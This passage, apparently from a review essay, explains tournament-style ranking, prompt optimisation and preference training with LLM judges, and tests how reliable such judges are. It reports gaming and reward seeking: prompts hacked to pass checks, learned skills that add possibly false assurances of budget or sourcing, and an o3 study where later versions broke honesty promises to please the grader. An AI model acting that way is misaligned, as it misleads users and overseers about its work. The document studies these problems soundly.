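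KIRA6, the success in the second set, also had mixed results. In one leukaemia cell line, 10 nanomolar was enough to halve growth, while the non-leukaemia control cells needed 180, which is encouraging. But two of the other three leukaemia lines needed 870 and 1,750 nanomolar, about five and ten times as much as the control cells, so against those lines the drug would do more harm to non-leukaemia cells than to the leukaemia.

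Co-Scientist also proposed seven drug combinations. In one leukaemia cell line, most combinations had more effect than expected from the drugs' separate effects. In another, the results were mixed, and some drugs worked against each other.

The fibrosis targets were tested in small liver tissues grown from human cells. Drugs aimed at two of the three reduced scarring without poisoning the cells. One of these drugs, vorinostat, is already approved to treat cancer.

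In a different kind of test, researchers asked Co-Scientist how certain pieces of DNA, which can carry genes for antibiotic resistance, spread to so many species of bacteria. The researchers had found the answer but not yet published it. After two days, the top-ranked hypothesis was the right one: the DNA gets into new species by using the tails of many different viruses. This is only one case, though, and the people who wrote the question knew the answer.

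Six successes out of 11 show that the ranked lists contain ideas worth testing, but not that highly rated ideas are more likely to succeed, because the researchers tested no low-rated ones for comparison. The experts may also have been good at spotting the best of the 30 drugs, so we can't tell how much the system contributed. Anyone running such a loop could better test whether ratings predict success by including a few low-rated candidates, with experts choosing from the high- and low-rated groups in the same way and without seeing the ratings.

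The experts' part did not take long. In the leukaemia study, a clinician spent less than an hour writing the goal, and the final choice took about three hours.

### DEEVO: evolving prompts by debate

Prompts are convenient for studying whether a loop works because they are quick to check when the task has known answers, whereas testing a hypothesis can take months. DEEVO, Nair and colleagues' system for combining prompts after a debate, starts with ten prompts and runs for five generations. In each generation, it pairs the prompts at random and tries both on the same randomly chosen task. Each debate lasts three rounds, and a final call to the model determines the winner. The new prompt takes more from the winner than from the loser, and 40% of new prompts also get a further change, such as an added instruction.

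Some places in the next generation are reserved for new prompts, and the rest go to the highest-rated prompts. Without reserved places, a new prompt rated 1000 would often lose its place to an older one that had already gained points. Ratings can't be used to choose among the new prompts, because they all start at 1000 and haven't yet been compared with any others.

DEEVO uses no correct answers while it runs, but its prompts did well when the researchers tested them. On a set of customer-service conversations, Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose the right action 83.7% of the time with DEEVO's prompt and 68.5% with a plain request. SPO, another method that compares outputs without an answer key, reached 77.3%. On navigation puzzles, the scores were 97.0 for DEEVO, 97.2 for SPO and 91.3 for the plain request.

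The loop produced better prompts, but the ratings predicted accuracy poorly. Nair and colleagues report correlations with accuracy of 0.137 for the average rating and 0.156 for the highest, so either rating accounts for only about 2% of the variation. Some of this weakness is unavoidable, since whether an answer is right also depends on how hard the question is. The ratings also rest on very few matches. A prompt plays one match per generation, so even one that survives every generation plays only five, and a prompt no better than its opponents would win all five once in 32 tries on average.

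The debates seem to matter more. When the researchers replaced them with a single call to a judge, accuracy on the customer-service task fell from 83.7% to 74.1%. Debates may produce better verdicts, but they also give the next step a transcript discussing each prompt's strengths and weaknesses, and this experiment doesn't separate the two effects.

Nair and colleagues warn that models that judge each other may develop their own criteria and drift from what the user wants. DEEVO also has no good rule for when to stop.

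### PrefPO: rewriting the loser

*PrefPO* (Singhal, Tambwekar and Maamari, 2026) tested whether Elo ratings help such a loop. The method picks two prompts from a pool and shows a judge their outputs but not the prompts. The judge chooses the better output and explains what was wrong with the other. A second model then uses that explanation to rewrite the losing prompt, and the new version joins the pool. Normally, PrefPO picks the two prompts at random. In the Elo version, every prompt starts with a rating of 1500, K is 32, and the two highest-rated prompts are always compared next.

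The test used 148 writing instructions with requirements that a program can check, such as a word limit. A prompt succeeded only if all 20 of its outputs met the requirements. Random choice succeeded on 82.4% of the instructions and Elo on 81.1%, a difference of two instructions.

Singhal and colleagues suggest that ratings based on single verdicts contain so little information that choosing by rating is effectively random. The scoring can also leave most of the pool unused. After the first match, the winner has 1516 points and the loser 1484, and the rewritten loser enters at 1500, so the top two are now the winner and the rewrite. If the winner wins again, the system rewrites the losing prompt, and that version becomes the next opponent. As long as one prompt keeps winning, it faces only successive rewrites of the same prompt.

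The prompts grew to 6.4 times their original length with Elo and 4.7 times with random choice, which fits this explanation if additions pile up when the system keeps rewriting the same prompt. A loop with so few matches would probably do better to spread its matches across the pool, or to take several verdicts per match before relying on the ratings.

PrefPO averaged 87.5% on nine reasoning tasks when the judge could see the correct answers and 83.9% when it could not. The difference was small on most tasks, but on one about ambiguous pronouns, accuracy fell from 81.8% to 67.7%. Without the answers, more training examples didn't help on that task, probably because the judge could not reliably tell which outputs were better.

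Using a stronger model to rewrite the prompts helped more than using a stronger judge. Singhal and colleagues started with GPT-4o in both roles. Switching to GPT-5 for rewriting gained 11.5 points on the writing instructions, while switching to it for judging gained 6.1 points. PrefPO reached 90% of its final success rate within the first five of its 15 rounds.

Some of the improvement came from what the researchers call prompt hacking. If the task allows up to 300 words, for example, a prompt that demands no more than 200 makes a pass more likely, but the user gets a shorter text than they asked for. A language model flagged this in 37% of PrefPO's prompts and 86% of those from TextGrad, a method that revises one prompt repeatedly. It also flagged 13% of the original, unoptimised prompts, so the comparison between the two methods is more reliable than the percentages themselves. Telling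 PrefPO to make only minimal changes lowered its figure to 31%, but also lowered its success rate on the instructions to 75.7%.

### CytoCoScientist: ratings choose and data decide

A loop can avoid relying on its judge for the final answer if it tests the top-rated ideas on real data and uses the results to update the ranking. *CytoCoScientist* (Huo, Pang and colleagues, 2026) describes a biology system that works this way. The system proposes hypotheses, writes code to analyse patient data, and uses the results to decide what to pursue next.

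In one study, the system looked for changes in the blood linked to death from sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. It first used Elo to rank 30 hypotheses about proteins and other substances in a single blood sample from each patient. After a separate review of the whole investigation, it switched to 24 new hypotheses about how amino acids and fats change in the same patient between the first day and the seventh. Comparing patients with themselves removes many differences between people that could be mistaken for effects of the disease. More debate about the first 30 hypotheses could not have produced this advantage, because it came from using different data.

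A result can affect the ranking only after it passes a series of checks. Programs first check that the analysis ran properly and used the right patients. A language model cannot override a failure at this stage. A language model then reviews the methods. The system rejects an analysis that scored well because of a flaw, such as information about the test patients leaking into its model. If a sound analysis finds no effect, the system keeps that result as evidence. New results can also change the rating of an old hypothesis, even if nobody has rewritten the hypothesis.

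These rules changed the outcome of some studies. In a study predicting lung cancer survival, the system rejected an approach that scored higher but was poorly calibrated. The approach it built instead ranked patients' survival in the right order 64.6% of the time, compared with 59.5% for DeepProg, an existing method. In a study of aortic tears, the system withdrew one of its claims for lack of support. But Huo and colleagues compare the whole system with older methods, so the results don't show how much the Elo ranking contributed. Because a language model reviews the methods, its mistakes can still let a flawed result through.

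This approach depends on data that can settle the question. Where none exist, someone has to run an experiment. Google has begun to connect Co-Scientist to laboratory equipment. In *Accelerating Scientific Research with Gemini in the Real-World*, Schmidgall and colleagues (2026) used Co-Scientist to design a safer way to make MXenes, a family of very thin materials, in a partly automated reactor. The run produced a layered material with important structural similarities to the intended one.

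## Training a model on tournament results

Tournaments and rewriting leave the model unchanged, so its first attempt at each new task is no better than before. Training uses the comparison results to adjust the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine what it writes. The model then does better on new tasks without a tournament, but it also repeats anything the judge wrongly rewarded.

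### Reinforcement learning and direct preference optimisation

In reinforcement learning, the model makes several attempts at a task, and each attempt receives a number called a reward. A training program adjusts the model's weights to make attempts with high rewards more likely and those with low rewards less likely. The updated model then makes new attempts. One common version, GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), compares each attempt only with the group of attempts at the same task. It subtracts the group's average reward from the attempt's reward and divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. The resulting number, called the advantage, determines whether the update makes the attempt more or less likely, and how strongly.

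Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, needs no separate reward. It works from a record of pairs, each with a winner and a loser, and applies the Bradley–Terry formula to them. The strength of an answer is

c × ln(π(answer) / π₀(answer))

where π is the probability that the model in training gives the answer, π₀ is the probability that the starting model gave it, and c is a constant. Training makes the recorded verdicts as probable as possible. As with ratings, only differences count, so a winning answer can even become less likely, provided the losing one falls further.

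A tournament's match record directly supplies the pairs of winning and losing answers that direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains on. But DPO usually uses a record made before training, and as the model changes, it may soon write answers unlike any in that record. Reinforcement learning avoids this problem by judging the model's new answers, but this requires running the judge throughout training.

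### When separate scores stop telling attempts apart

For an open-ended task such as planning a trip, a judge can supply the reward by scoring each attempt separately. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *ArenaRL*, argue that this breaks down as the model improves, a problem they call discriminative collapse. The model's attempts become more alike, and the judge gives nearly all of them between 0.8 and 0.9 out of 1. The judge's scores also vary when it rates the same attempt again. In the example group the researchers analysed, this noise was about as large as the differences between attempts.

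GRPO divides scores by their standard deviation, which amplifies the judge's noise when the attempts are close in quality. Suppose the true quality of the attempts has a standard deviation of 0.02 and the judge's noise has the same. The correlation between score and quality is then about 0.71, which is enough to learn from. If training narrows the standard deviation of true quality to 0.005 and the noise stays the same, the correlation drops to about 0.24. Because GRPO rescales both groups to the same spread, the updates are as large as before, even though the differences in score are now mostly noise.

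ArenaRL, which Zhang and colleagues developed at Alibaba, replaces the separate scores with a ranking from a tournament. This helps only if the judge compares attempts more accurately than it scores them individually. A ranking also spreads attempts across the full range of ranks, however similar they are, so it amplifies noise if the judge can't tell them apart.

### From the bracket to the reward

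ArenaRL's tournament is a knockout with seeding, as in tennis, so that strong attempts don't eliminate each other early. The model first makes one attempt by always choosing the most likely next word. The judge compares every other attempt with this one, and the resulting scores determine the seeding. The top seed then meets the bottom seed, and so on through the bracket.

In each comparison, the judge reads the request and both attempts, including the reasoning and the calls to tools such as a map search. It scores each attempt, then scores them again with the order swapped, and the attempt with the higher total wins. Attempts that are eliminated later rank higher, and those that lose in the same round are ranked by their average score across the matches played so far.

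Seeding and the knockout each take N − 1 comparisons, so a group of 16 needs 30 comparisons, against 120 for a round-robin. Guan and Du found that a random draw was good enough for picking one winner, but training uses every attempt's place in the ranking. With a random draw, a good attempt that met the eventual winner in the first round would finish in the bottom half, and training would make the model less likely to produce similar attempts.

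The rank, counted from 0 for the winner, becomes a reward

r = 1 − rank/(N − 1)

and the program then subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation, as in GRPO. For a fully ranked group of eight, the rewards run from 1 to 0 in steps of one seventh. Their mean is 0.5 and their standard deviation 0.327.

| Finish in a group of eight | Reward r | Normalised reward |
|---|---|---|
| Winner | 1.00 | +1.53 |
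| Losing finalist | 0.86 | +1.09 |
| Losing semi-finalists | 0.71, 0.57 | +0.65, +0.22 |
| First-round losers | 0.43, 0.29, 0.14, 0.00 | −0.22, −0.65, −1.09, −1.53 |

These numbers are the same for every group of eight because they depend only on how the plans rank against each other, not on whether any of them is good. If all eight travel plans exceed the traveller's budget, the least bad one still gets +1.53, and training makes plans like it more likely. Training also makes an excellent plan less likely if it ranks last among eight excellent ones, because it gets −1.53.

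GRPO also discards a group's average score when it subtracts the mean. But if eight equally bad plans get identical scores, GRPO gives them all an advantage of zero and the model learns nothing from them, whereas a full ranking always produces a winner and a loser. Ranking also discards the size of each win, so a plan that barely wins gets the same reward as one that is far better than the rest.

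The average reward is also 0.5 at every step of training, so the reward curve can't show progress, just as ratings can't when the whole pool improves evenly.

A purely relative reward has an advantage early in training, when every attempt is poor. Zhang and colleagues trained a model on travel planning without first showing it any examples. On requests to find nearby places, its win rate rose from 0 to 71% in 160 steps.

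### What ArenaRL achieved

The main experiments used Qwen3-8B, a small open model. In most of them, the model was first trained to imitate example solutions from stronger models, then trained with reinforcement learning. The travel tasks included planning a multi-stop route, a day in one city, and a multi-day trip. Other tasks required the model to search the web and write a research report. Two judges compared each result with one from a strong commercial model, and the measure of success was how often the trained model won, excluding ties.

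On the travel tasks, imitation alone gave a win rate of 16.4%. GRPO with separate scores left it unchanged, while ArenaRL raised it to 41.8%. On research reports, ArenaRL won 64.3% of the time and GRPO 25.2%, but these figures understate the gap because they count only finished reports. ArenaRL finished 99% of its reports, imitation alone 32% and GRPO 17%. GRPO's reports went unfinished mostly because the model ran out of room for text. If unfinished reports count as losses, ArenaRL wins about 64% of the time, GRPO 4% and imitation 5%.

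ArenaRL also averaged 80.3 points on three writing benchmarks, against 73.6 for GRPO and 72.2 for imitation alone.

These results may be biased because Qwen3-Max, the judge in training, was also one of the two judges in the travel and research tests. It may have favoured habits that it had rewarded in training. Zhang and colleagues answer that the automatic verdicts matched human ones 73.9% of the time. That is fair agreement, but it doesn't show whether the verdicts that didn't match favour ArenaRL. People would have to compare the trained models' outputs directly to find out.

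The comparison with GRPO also changed both the scoring method and what the judge saw. ArenaRL's judge saw the reasoning and tool calls, but GRPO's saw only the final answers. *ArenaFlow* (Zhang, Ding and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up from largely the same team, helps to separate the two effects by including Pref-GRPO, which compares every pair in a group using only the final answers.

| Method, after imitation | What the judge saw | Travel tasks | Research reports (share finished) |
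|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, separate scores | Answers | 16.4% | 25.2% (17%) |
| Pref-GRPO, all pairs | Answers | 32.2% | 47.3% (96%) |
| ArenaRL, seeded knockout | Answers and reasoning | 41.8% | 64.3% (99%) |

Changing from scores to comparisons nearly doubled the win rate on travel tasks. The judge saw only answers in both cases, so comparison itself seems to help a great deal, and showing the judge the reasoning may explain much of the remaining improvement. Surprisingly, GRPO did not learn to finish its reports, though even a crude score should penalise a missing answer. Its set-up may have been weak for reasons unrelated to scoring answers separately.

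The choice of tournament format mattered less. With groups of eight, training on the seeded knockout gave a travel win rate of 32.5%, and training on a round-robin, which used twice as many comparisons, gave 32.9%. A double-elimination format, which removes an attempt after two losses, gave 30.2% with a random draw. The test had 250 requests, so each figure has a standard error of about three points, and the differences could be due to chance.

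The win rate rose with group size, from 20.8% with two attempts per group to 32.5% with eight and 41.8% with 16. A larger group gives the model better attempts to learn from, but it requires more writing and judging at every step.

Alibaba also tested ArenaRL on its own map service. On requests with explicit criteria for success, the trained model found places more accurately than the one it replaced. This is useful evidence because it doesn't depend only on a judge's preferences between plans.

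### ArenaFlow: credit for particular steps

ArenaRL gives every step of an attempt the same advantage. An attempt that produces a winning travel plan might include one search that kept the plan within budget and several pointless ones, and training reinforces them all equally. ArenaFlow has the judge pick the winner of each match and identify the steps that decided it.

Steps that the judge names in later rounds count for more, because they helped to beat stronger opponents. The program gives each step a credit g between 0 and 1, and calculates the advantage of that step from the advantage A of the whole attempt:

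A(step) = A + max(A, 0) × g

The step with the most credit in a winning attempt therefore gets twice the usual advantage, which in a group of eight would be 3.06 instead of 1.53. ArenaFlow doesn't adjust steps in attempts with a negative advantage, so it doesn't identify which step caused a loss.

The judge also writes down strategies from the matches. A language model merges the strategies from the winner's matches into a "skill", a short set of instructions, and stores it. For a new request, the system adds three skills to the model's prompt, choosing those that fit the request and have helped before. The judge checks whether the decisive steps used these skills. Once a skill has been used at least five times, the system retires it if its record is worse than average.

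Without examples to imitate first, ArenaFlow won 55.4% of travel comparisons and ArenaRL won 35.9%. For research reports, the figure rose from 54.7% to 69.1%. The extra computation was modest. For eight groups of 16 attempts, calls to a language model rose from 240 to 248, and the amount of text processed grew by about 30%.

The stored skills contributed more to this gain than the finer rewards did. Without the skills, the travel win rate fell to 41.2%, whereas without the credit for steps it fell only to 48.6%. The skills are written by a much stronger model than Qwen3-8B and placed in the prompt, much like the summaries of wins and losses in Co-Scientist. Part of the improvement may therefore come from the stronger model's advice.

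The skills also show how a system can pick up a judge's preferences. One requires every travel plan to include an itemised budget and a statement that the plan stays within it. The budget helps the traveller, but the statement could win matches even if it is false. A sample research report ends with an assurance that all its data come from authoritative sources, which could also win matches whether or not it is true.

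Zhang and colleagues tested whether the results depend on the training judge. The travel win rate was 56.8% with OpenAI's GPT-5 as judge and 55.4% with Qwen3-Max. GPT-5 was not a judge in the final test, so overlap between training and test judges can't explain most of the gain. But models share some preferences, and the best result (59.6%) came from training with Claude 4.5 Sonnet, which is closely related to the other test judge. On a separate research benchmark with Gemini 2.5 Pro as judge, ArenaFlow scored 43.2 and ArenaRL 37.6.

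### Seeking a policy that no rival beats

ArenaRL forces each group into a single order, which is a problem when preferences form a cycle. In the earlier example, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 70% of the time. If A and C are rarely matched, A gets the highest rating. Training on those ratings would push the model towards always answering A, and a rival that always answered C would beat it 70% of the time.

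A model that gives each of the three answers a third of the time does better. Against a rival that always answers A, it wins 50% of the time when it answers A, 30% when it answers B and 70% when it answers C, which averages to 50%. It also wins 50% of the time against a rival that always answers B or one that always answers C. Game theorists call this a Nash equilibrium, and one always exists for such a contest if the model may mix its answers. How a model chooses its answers is called its policy, and the goal is a policy that no rival beats more than half the time.

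Such a policy can differ sharply from the one with the best average. Suppose answer A beats B 90% of the time, B beats C 60% of the time and C beats A 60% of the time. A has the highest average win rate, at 65%, and C wins only half its matches. But the unbeaten policy gives answer C two thirds of the time and A and B one sixth each, because a model that always gave A would lose to C 60% of the time.

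If one answer beats every other, the unbeaten policy always gives that answer. In the three-player example from Bertrand and colleagues, it would always choose the first player, who beats both others, even though Elo rates the second player higher.

Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023) proposed training towards this goal in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*. They first train a judge on human choices to predict which of two answers people would prefer. The model then learns to beat a blend of its current and starting versions. In their tests on summarising text, training against the blend worked better than training against either version alone.

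*Self-Play Preference Optimization* (Wu, Sun and colleagues, 2024) uses the current model as the opponent. It draws several answers to a request, estimates how often each beats the model's other answers, and changes the probability of each answer y by the rule

new π(y) ∝ old π(y) × e^(η × win rate of y)

where η sets the size of the step. In three rounds, this raised the win rate of a small Mistral model against GPT-4 Turbo from 17.1% to 28.5%, after an adjustment for length. *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Swamy, Dann and colleagues, 2024) uses an even simpler reward, the share of the model's other attempts that an attempt beats. Pref-GRPO's comparison of every pair gives the same kind of reward.

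In the balanced cycle, if a model already gives the three answers equally often, each has a win rate of 50%, so this rule does not change the mixture. A knockout would still produce a winner, but which answer won would depend on the draw.

Later work found that the equilibrium can be hard to reach. If the model mostly answers A, then C wins most often and becomes more common. This favours B, and B's rise then favours A again. The policy can keep circling in this way, and the mathematical guarantee applies only to the average of all the versions produced during training. *Magnetic Preference Optimization* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2024) points out that using this average means storing many models, and proposes a training method in which the latest version of the model converges.

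How much this matters depends on how common cycles are. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (Liu, Long and colleagues, 2025) proves that a single reward scale can represent majority preferences only if they contain no cycles. In its model, where tastes vary randomly, cycles become almost certain as the number of possible answers grows. Real preferences are less random, and the stronger judge in Xu and colleagues' test seldom produced cycles.

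An unbeaten policy is unbeaten only according to the judge used to compare answers. If the judge always prefers the longer answer, its preferences contain no cycles, and the equilibrium policy writes answers as long as possible.

### Learning to please the grader

Training against any grader can also change a model's goal. The model may learn to do the task well, or to work out what the grader rewards and produce that. The two look the same as long as the grader rewards what users want.

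*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to tell them apart. The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different points in a reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. They trained two copies of each version on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. One copy's documents said that the grader preferred one style of code and users preferred the opposite, while the other copy's documents said the reverse. A copy that follows the grader will write in the style its documents say the grader prefers.

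The researchers planted the beliefs through documents because a model may suspect a test if it reads them in a prompt. They always made the grader's preferences conflict with someone else's, because otherwise a model might assume that users want whatever the grader rewards. Before testing o3, they checked that the method gave the right answer for models they had trained to please one party.

On average across 14 coding tests, later versions of o3 sided with the grader more than earlier versions did. Their preferences between other parties changed much less. Another test made the model choose between keeping a promise to be honest and breaking it to finish a task.

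| Version of o3 | Promise broken, grader rewards finishing | Promise broken, grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version broke its promise about as often before it read any documents, so the 87% is roughly its normal rate. Believing that the grader rewards honesty did change its behaviour. Its honesty had come to depend heavily on what it thought would earn a reward.

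Training OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b to cheat on tests raised its average shift towards the grader's preference from 33 to 86 percentage points.

In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) ran a version of the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. This doesn't contradict the o3 result, because the two models and their training differ in many ways, but it shows that reinforcement learning does not always produce a measurable effect.

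One possible reason for the difference is how varied the training is, which *Physics of RL* explores with a simple mathematical model. Suppose training covers 100 kinds of task, each with its own trick. Each trick is reinforced on only one kind of task, but working out what the grader rewards can be reinforced on all 100. In the mathematical model, even a very rare tendency to think about reward becomes dominant if the training is varied enough.

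Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, offers a way to measure such pressures. Its framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, shows which parts of training make a trait more or less common. If a trait such as pleasing the grader spreads, developers could change the part of training responsible instead of only penalising the behaviour when they see it.

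Neither the o3 study nor this framework is specific to pairwise rewards. The study's invented documents described an automatic code grader, with no tournament. But a tournament judge is also a grader with consistent preferences, and a model that learns them will win matches. A developer could test whether a tournament-trained model has learned to do this by teaching two copies of it opposite beliefs about what the judge prefers.

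## Testing a judge before optimising against it

Tournaments, rewriting and training all need a judge that can pick the best of several candidates for the same task. Most checks on judges instead measure how well the judge's scores match trusted scores across a pool of answers to many different prompts. A judge can do well on such a check by separating the prompts that every model answers well from those that every model answers poorly, even if it can't rank four answers to the same prompt.

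Such a judge may still be good enough to rank models, because a model's average covers hundreds or thousands of prompts and many of the judge's errors cancel out. This averaging doesn't help when the judge is choosing between answers to a single prompt.

### How much of the possible gain a judge delivers

Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, measured the difference on 5,000 prompts from Arena. Each prompt had four answers, three from Llama 3.3 70B and one from a larger Llama model. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored each answer separately from 0 to 100. Landesberg compared these scores with reference scores from an earlier project, which only approximate quality.

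Across all 20,000 answers, the correlation between the two sets of scores was 0.47. Landesberg then subtracted each prompt's average from its scores, leaving only the differences between answers to the same prompt, and the correlation fell to 0.27.

Differences between prompts made up 74% of the variance in GPT-5's scores and 81% of the variance in the reference scores. These figures imply that ranking within prompts contributed only about 0.06 of the 0.47, so a judge that ranked the answers to each prompt at random would still have reached about 0.41.

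To express what this means for best-of-N selection, Landesberg uses a measure called recovery:

recovery = (judge's picks − random picks) / (best candidates − random picks)

Each term is an average quality over all prompts. Recovery is 0% for a judge no better than chance and 100% for one that always picks the best candidate.

In Landesberg's example, four answers to one prompt have qualities of 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68. A random pick has an expected quality of 0.7425, so a judge can add at most 0.1575. If the judge gives all four the same top score, the choice is random and recovers 0% of that gain. The table shows three other cases.

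| What the judge picks | Expected quality | Recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Any of the four, because all tie | 0.7425 | 0% |
| The best half the time, otherwise one of the rest at random | 0.795 | 33% |
| Always the second-best | 0.70 | −27% |
| Always the best | 0.90 | 100% |

Always picking the second-best answer is worse than picking at random here, because the best answer is so good that it raises the average above every other answer.

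In the main test, GPT-5's recovery was 21.0%. It picked the best of the four answers 31.6% of the time, compared with 25% for a random pick. One reason for these low figures is that it used only about 20 different scores, so it gave two answers to the same prompt the same score 67% of the time.

Rescaling a judge's scores to match the reference scores more closely doesn't solve this, because the judge's scores stay in the same order. Landesberg tried it on five judges. The overall correlation rose by about 23% on average, but recovery hardly changed. A developer who tracked only the overall correlation would have thought the judge had got better at choosing.

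The choice of judge made a large difference. Landesberg compared five on a sample of 500 prompts.

| Judge | Correlation, all answers | Correlation within prompts | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 69% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 48% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 44% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 24% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.31 | 0.23 | 19% |

Reaching half of the possible gain took a within-prompt correlation of roughly 0.4. GPT-5.2's result suggests that newer judges may do much better than the headline figure.

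A test full of easy cases can also make a judge look ready for use when it isn't. Landesberg's data include a fifth, deliberately bad answer to each prompt. Adding it raises GPT-5's overall correlation from 0.47 to 0.82 and its recovery from 21% to 67%, although GPT-5 is no better at separating the four similar answers.

Best-of-N selection usually draws all its candidates from one model, which makes them more alike. In a pilot with four answers from the same model to each of 24 prompts, GPT-4.1-mini's scores correlated at 0.70 overall with a stronger judge's, but its recovery was only 2.2%, though the pilot is too small for a reliable figure. On 512 maths problems, where every answer is either right or wrong, recovery was 30%, so imperfect reference scores can't fully explain the low recovery in the main test.

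### Scores or pairwise verdicts

Asking a judge to compare two answers directly avoids most ties. Landesberg had GPT-5 judge the same 7,000 pairs by scoring each answer separately and by comparing the two directly. With direct comparison, the share of ties fell from 60% to 4% and recovery rose from 21.1% to 61.2%. GPT-5 could often detect differences that its separate scores didn't show: on pairs where those scores had tied but the reference scores differed, its direct verdicts were right 78.5% of the time.

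These figures are for choosing between two answers, and 500 of the pairs included a deliberately bad one that was easy to spot. Landesberg also tried a full round-robin among four answers, where direct comparison did worse than separate scores. With GPT-4.1-mini on 100 prompts, comparisons recovered 12% and scores recovered 26%. With GPT-5 on 40 prompts, comparisons recovered 69% and scores recovered 80%. The judge also had to process more than twice as much text for the comparisons. GPT-5's separate scores had recovered only 21% in the main test, so a result from 40 prompts can be far from that of a larger sample.

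Kim (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Scores Are Unreliable Optimization Signals in Closed-Loop Table Recognition*, tested both formats on a task with an exact measure of quality. A model reads a picture of a table and reproduces it in HTML. A program then compares the result with the correct table in structure and content, and calculates a similarity between 0 and 1.

Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite wrote each table, then criticised and revised it seven times, which gave eight versions. Kim tested whether the same model could pick the best of the eight, either by its scores or in a knockout where it judged every match in both orders. The results table gives the average change in similarity from the first version.

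| Version chosen | 476 financial tables | 272 tables from other documents |
|---|---|---|
| Random | −0.014 | +0.003 |
| Highest score, ties broken at random | −0.014 | +0.006 |
| Knockout winner | −0.019 | +0.006 |
| Best of the eight | +0.019 | +0.026 |

For the financial tables, keeping the first version worked better than either way of using the judge. In pairwise comparisons between versions that differed in accuracy, the judge picked the more accurate one 48% of the time for financial tables and 49% for the others, about the same as chance.

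Ties don't explain this failure. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored the versions of 75 tables and gave equal scores to only 13% of differing pairs, but its scores didn't predict accuracy either. In Landesberg's test, comparisons revealed knowledge that didn't show in the scores. Here the judges seem to have had little such knowledge, so changing the format couldn't help.

Part of the problem was that the judge and the reference table followed different formats. In one example, the first version puts a section label in an ordinary cell, as the reference does. The judge marks this as an error, and the revision stretches the label across the whole row, a layout many web designers would approve of. Some of the measured loss may therefore not bother a reader. But a judge that follows a different convention will keep choosing the wrong version for anyone who has to meet the reference format.

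The judge did better when the candidates differed more. Kim repeated the test on 100 tables with Claude Haiku 4.5 as the writer, and the same judge beat random choice. Haiku's first versions averaged 0.57, compared with 0.79 for Gemini's, so they had much more room for improvement.

### Finding one flaw in a long piece of work

Long outputs are harder to judge because one serious error may take up only a sentence. In *Time to REFLECT*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) measured how well judges notice such errors in the work of research agents, AI systems that search for information and write a report. They took records of the agents' work and had a language model add one specific flaw to a copy of each, such as a misread source. Two annotators then checked that the flaw was in the copy and not in the original. A judge passed if it scored the original higher than the flawed copy.

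None of the 14 judges was reliable. The best pass rates were 46% for flaws in reasoning, 55% for flaws in tool use and 48% for flaws in the final report. A tie counts as a failure, so a rate below 50% doesn't mean that a judge was worse than chance, but a tie doesn't help to choose a candidate.

Judging one step or passage at a time helped. For reasoning flaws, GPT-5.4's pass rate rose from 37% to 56% and Gemini 3.1 Pro's from 24% to 55%. In normal use, nobody knows where the flaw is, so the judge would have to check every step.

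The researchers also had judges pick the original from a set that included four to seven flawed copies. Judges succeeded less often than on single pairs, and the drop was largest when they had to read the full record of the agent's work. Some drop is inevitable because the original now has to outscore every copy. If a judge had an independent 80% chance of scoring the original above each copy, it would pick the original over five copies only 33% of the time. Accuracy on single pairs therefore overstates how often a judge will find the best candidate in a batch.

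### Agreement with experts on research ideas

For research ideas, such as those Co-Scientist ranks, researchers compare judges with experts. The results seem to conflict.

Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*, asked scientists to rate AI-written hypotheses based on the scientists' own recent papers. They collected 25,139 sets of ratings for qualities such as novelty, feasibility and the chance of being true. Three AI judges then rated hypotheses using the same instructions. No judge's ratings correlated above 0.35 with the scientists' on any quality. The judges gave almost everything a fairly good rating, whereas the scientists rated weak ideas harshly.

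Artiles, Weiss and colleagues (2026) got a more favourable result in *The Alien Space of Science*. They had an automated system develop research ideas, run small experiments and write reports. GPT-5.5 compared ten pairs of these reports, and five experts also judged each pair. GPT-5.5 agreed with an individual expert 68% of the time, while two experts agreed with each other 58% of the time.

In *Ideation Arena* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), 105 computer scientists made over 6,000 blind comparisons of AI-written research proposals. Fourteen AI judges agreed with these experts on overall quality between 59.5% and 72.6% of the time. Agreement on feasibility was lower, at 55% to 65%.

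| Study | Material | Judge agrees with expert | Two experts agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bao and colleagues | Short hypotheses | 53–61% | 61%, on conference papers |
| *Ideation Arena* | Full proposals | 60–73% | 57% |
| Artiles and colleagues | Reports with experiments | 68% | 58% |

Part of the conflict comes from the use of different units. If both sets of ratings follow bell curves, a correlation of 0.35 means that judge and expert put two ideas in the same order about 61% of the time, so it is closer to 68% agreement than it sounds. When Bao and colleagues had judges compare pairs directly, agreement was 53 to 61%.

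The judges also differed. Bao and colleagues used older models, such as Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek R1. In *Ideation Arena*, the newer Gemini 3 Pro came first and the oldest judge, GPT-4o, came last at 59.5%, which is within the range Bao and colleagues found.

The task probably matters too. A full proposal gives a judge more information than a short hypothesis, and a report with results gives it still more. The lowest-rated proposals in *Ideation Arena* were often brief, vague or incomplete, which a judge can notice without knowing the field. The proposals in the study also came from 24 systems of very different strength, with Elo ratings from 675 to 1294. Someone choosing among ideas from one model will compare pairs that are closer in quality and should expect lower agreement.

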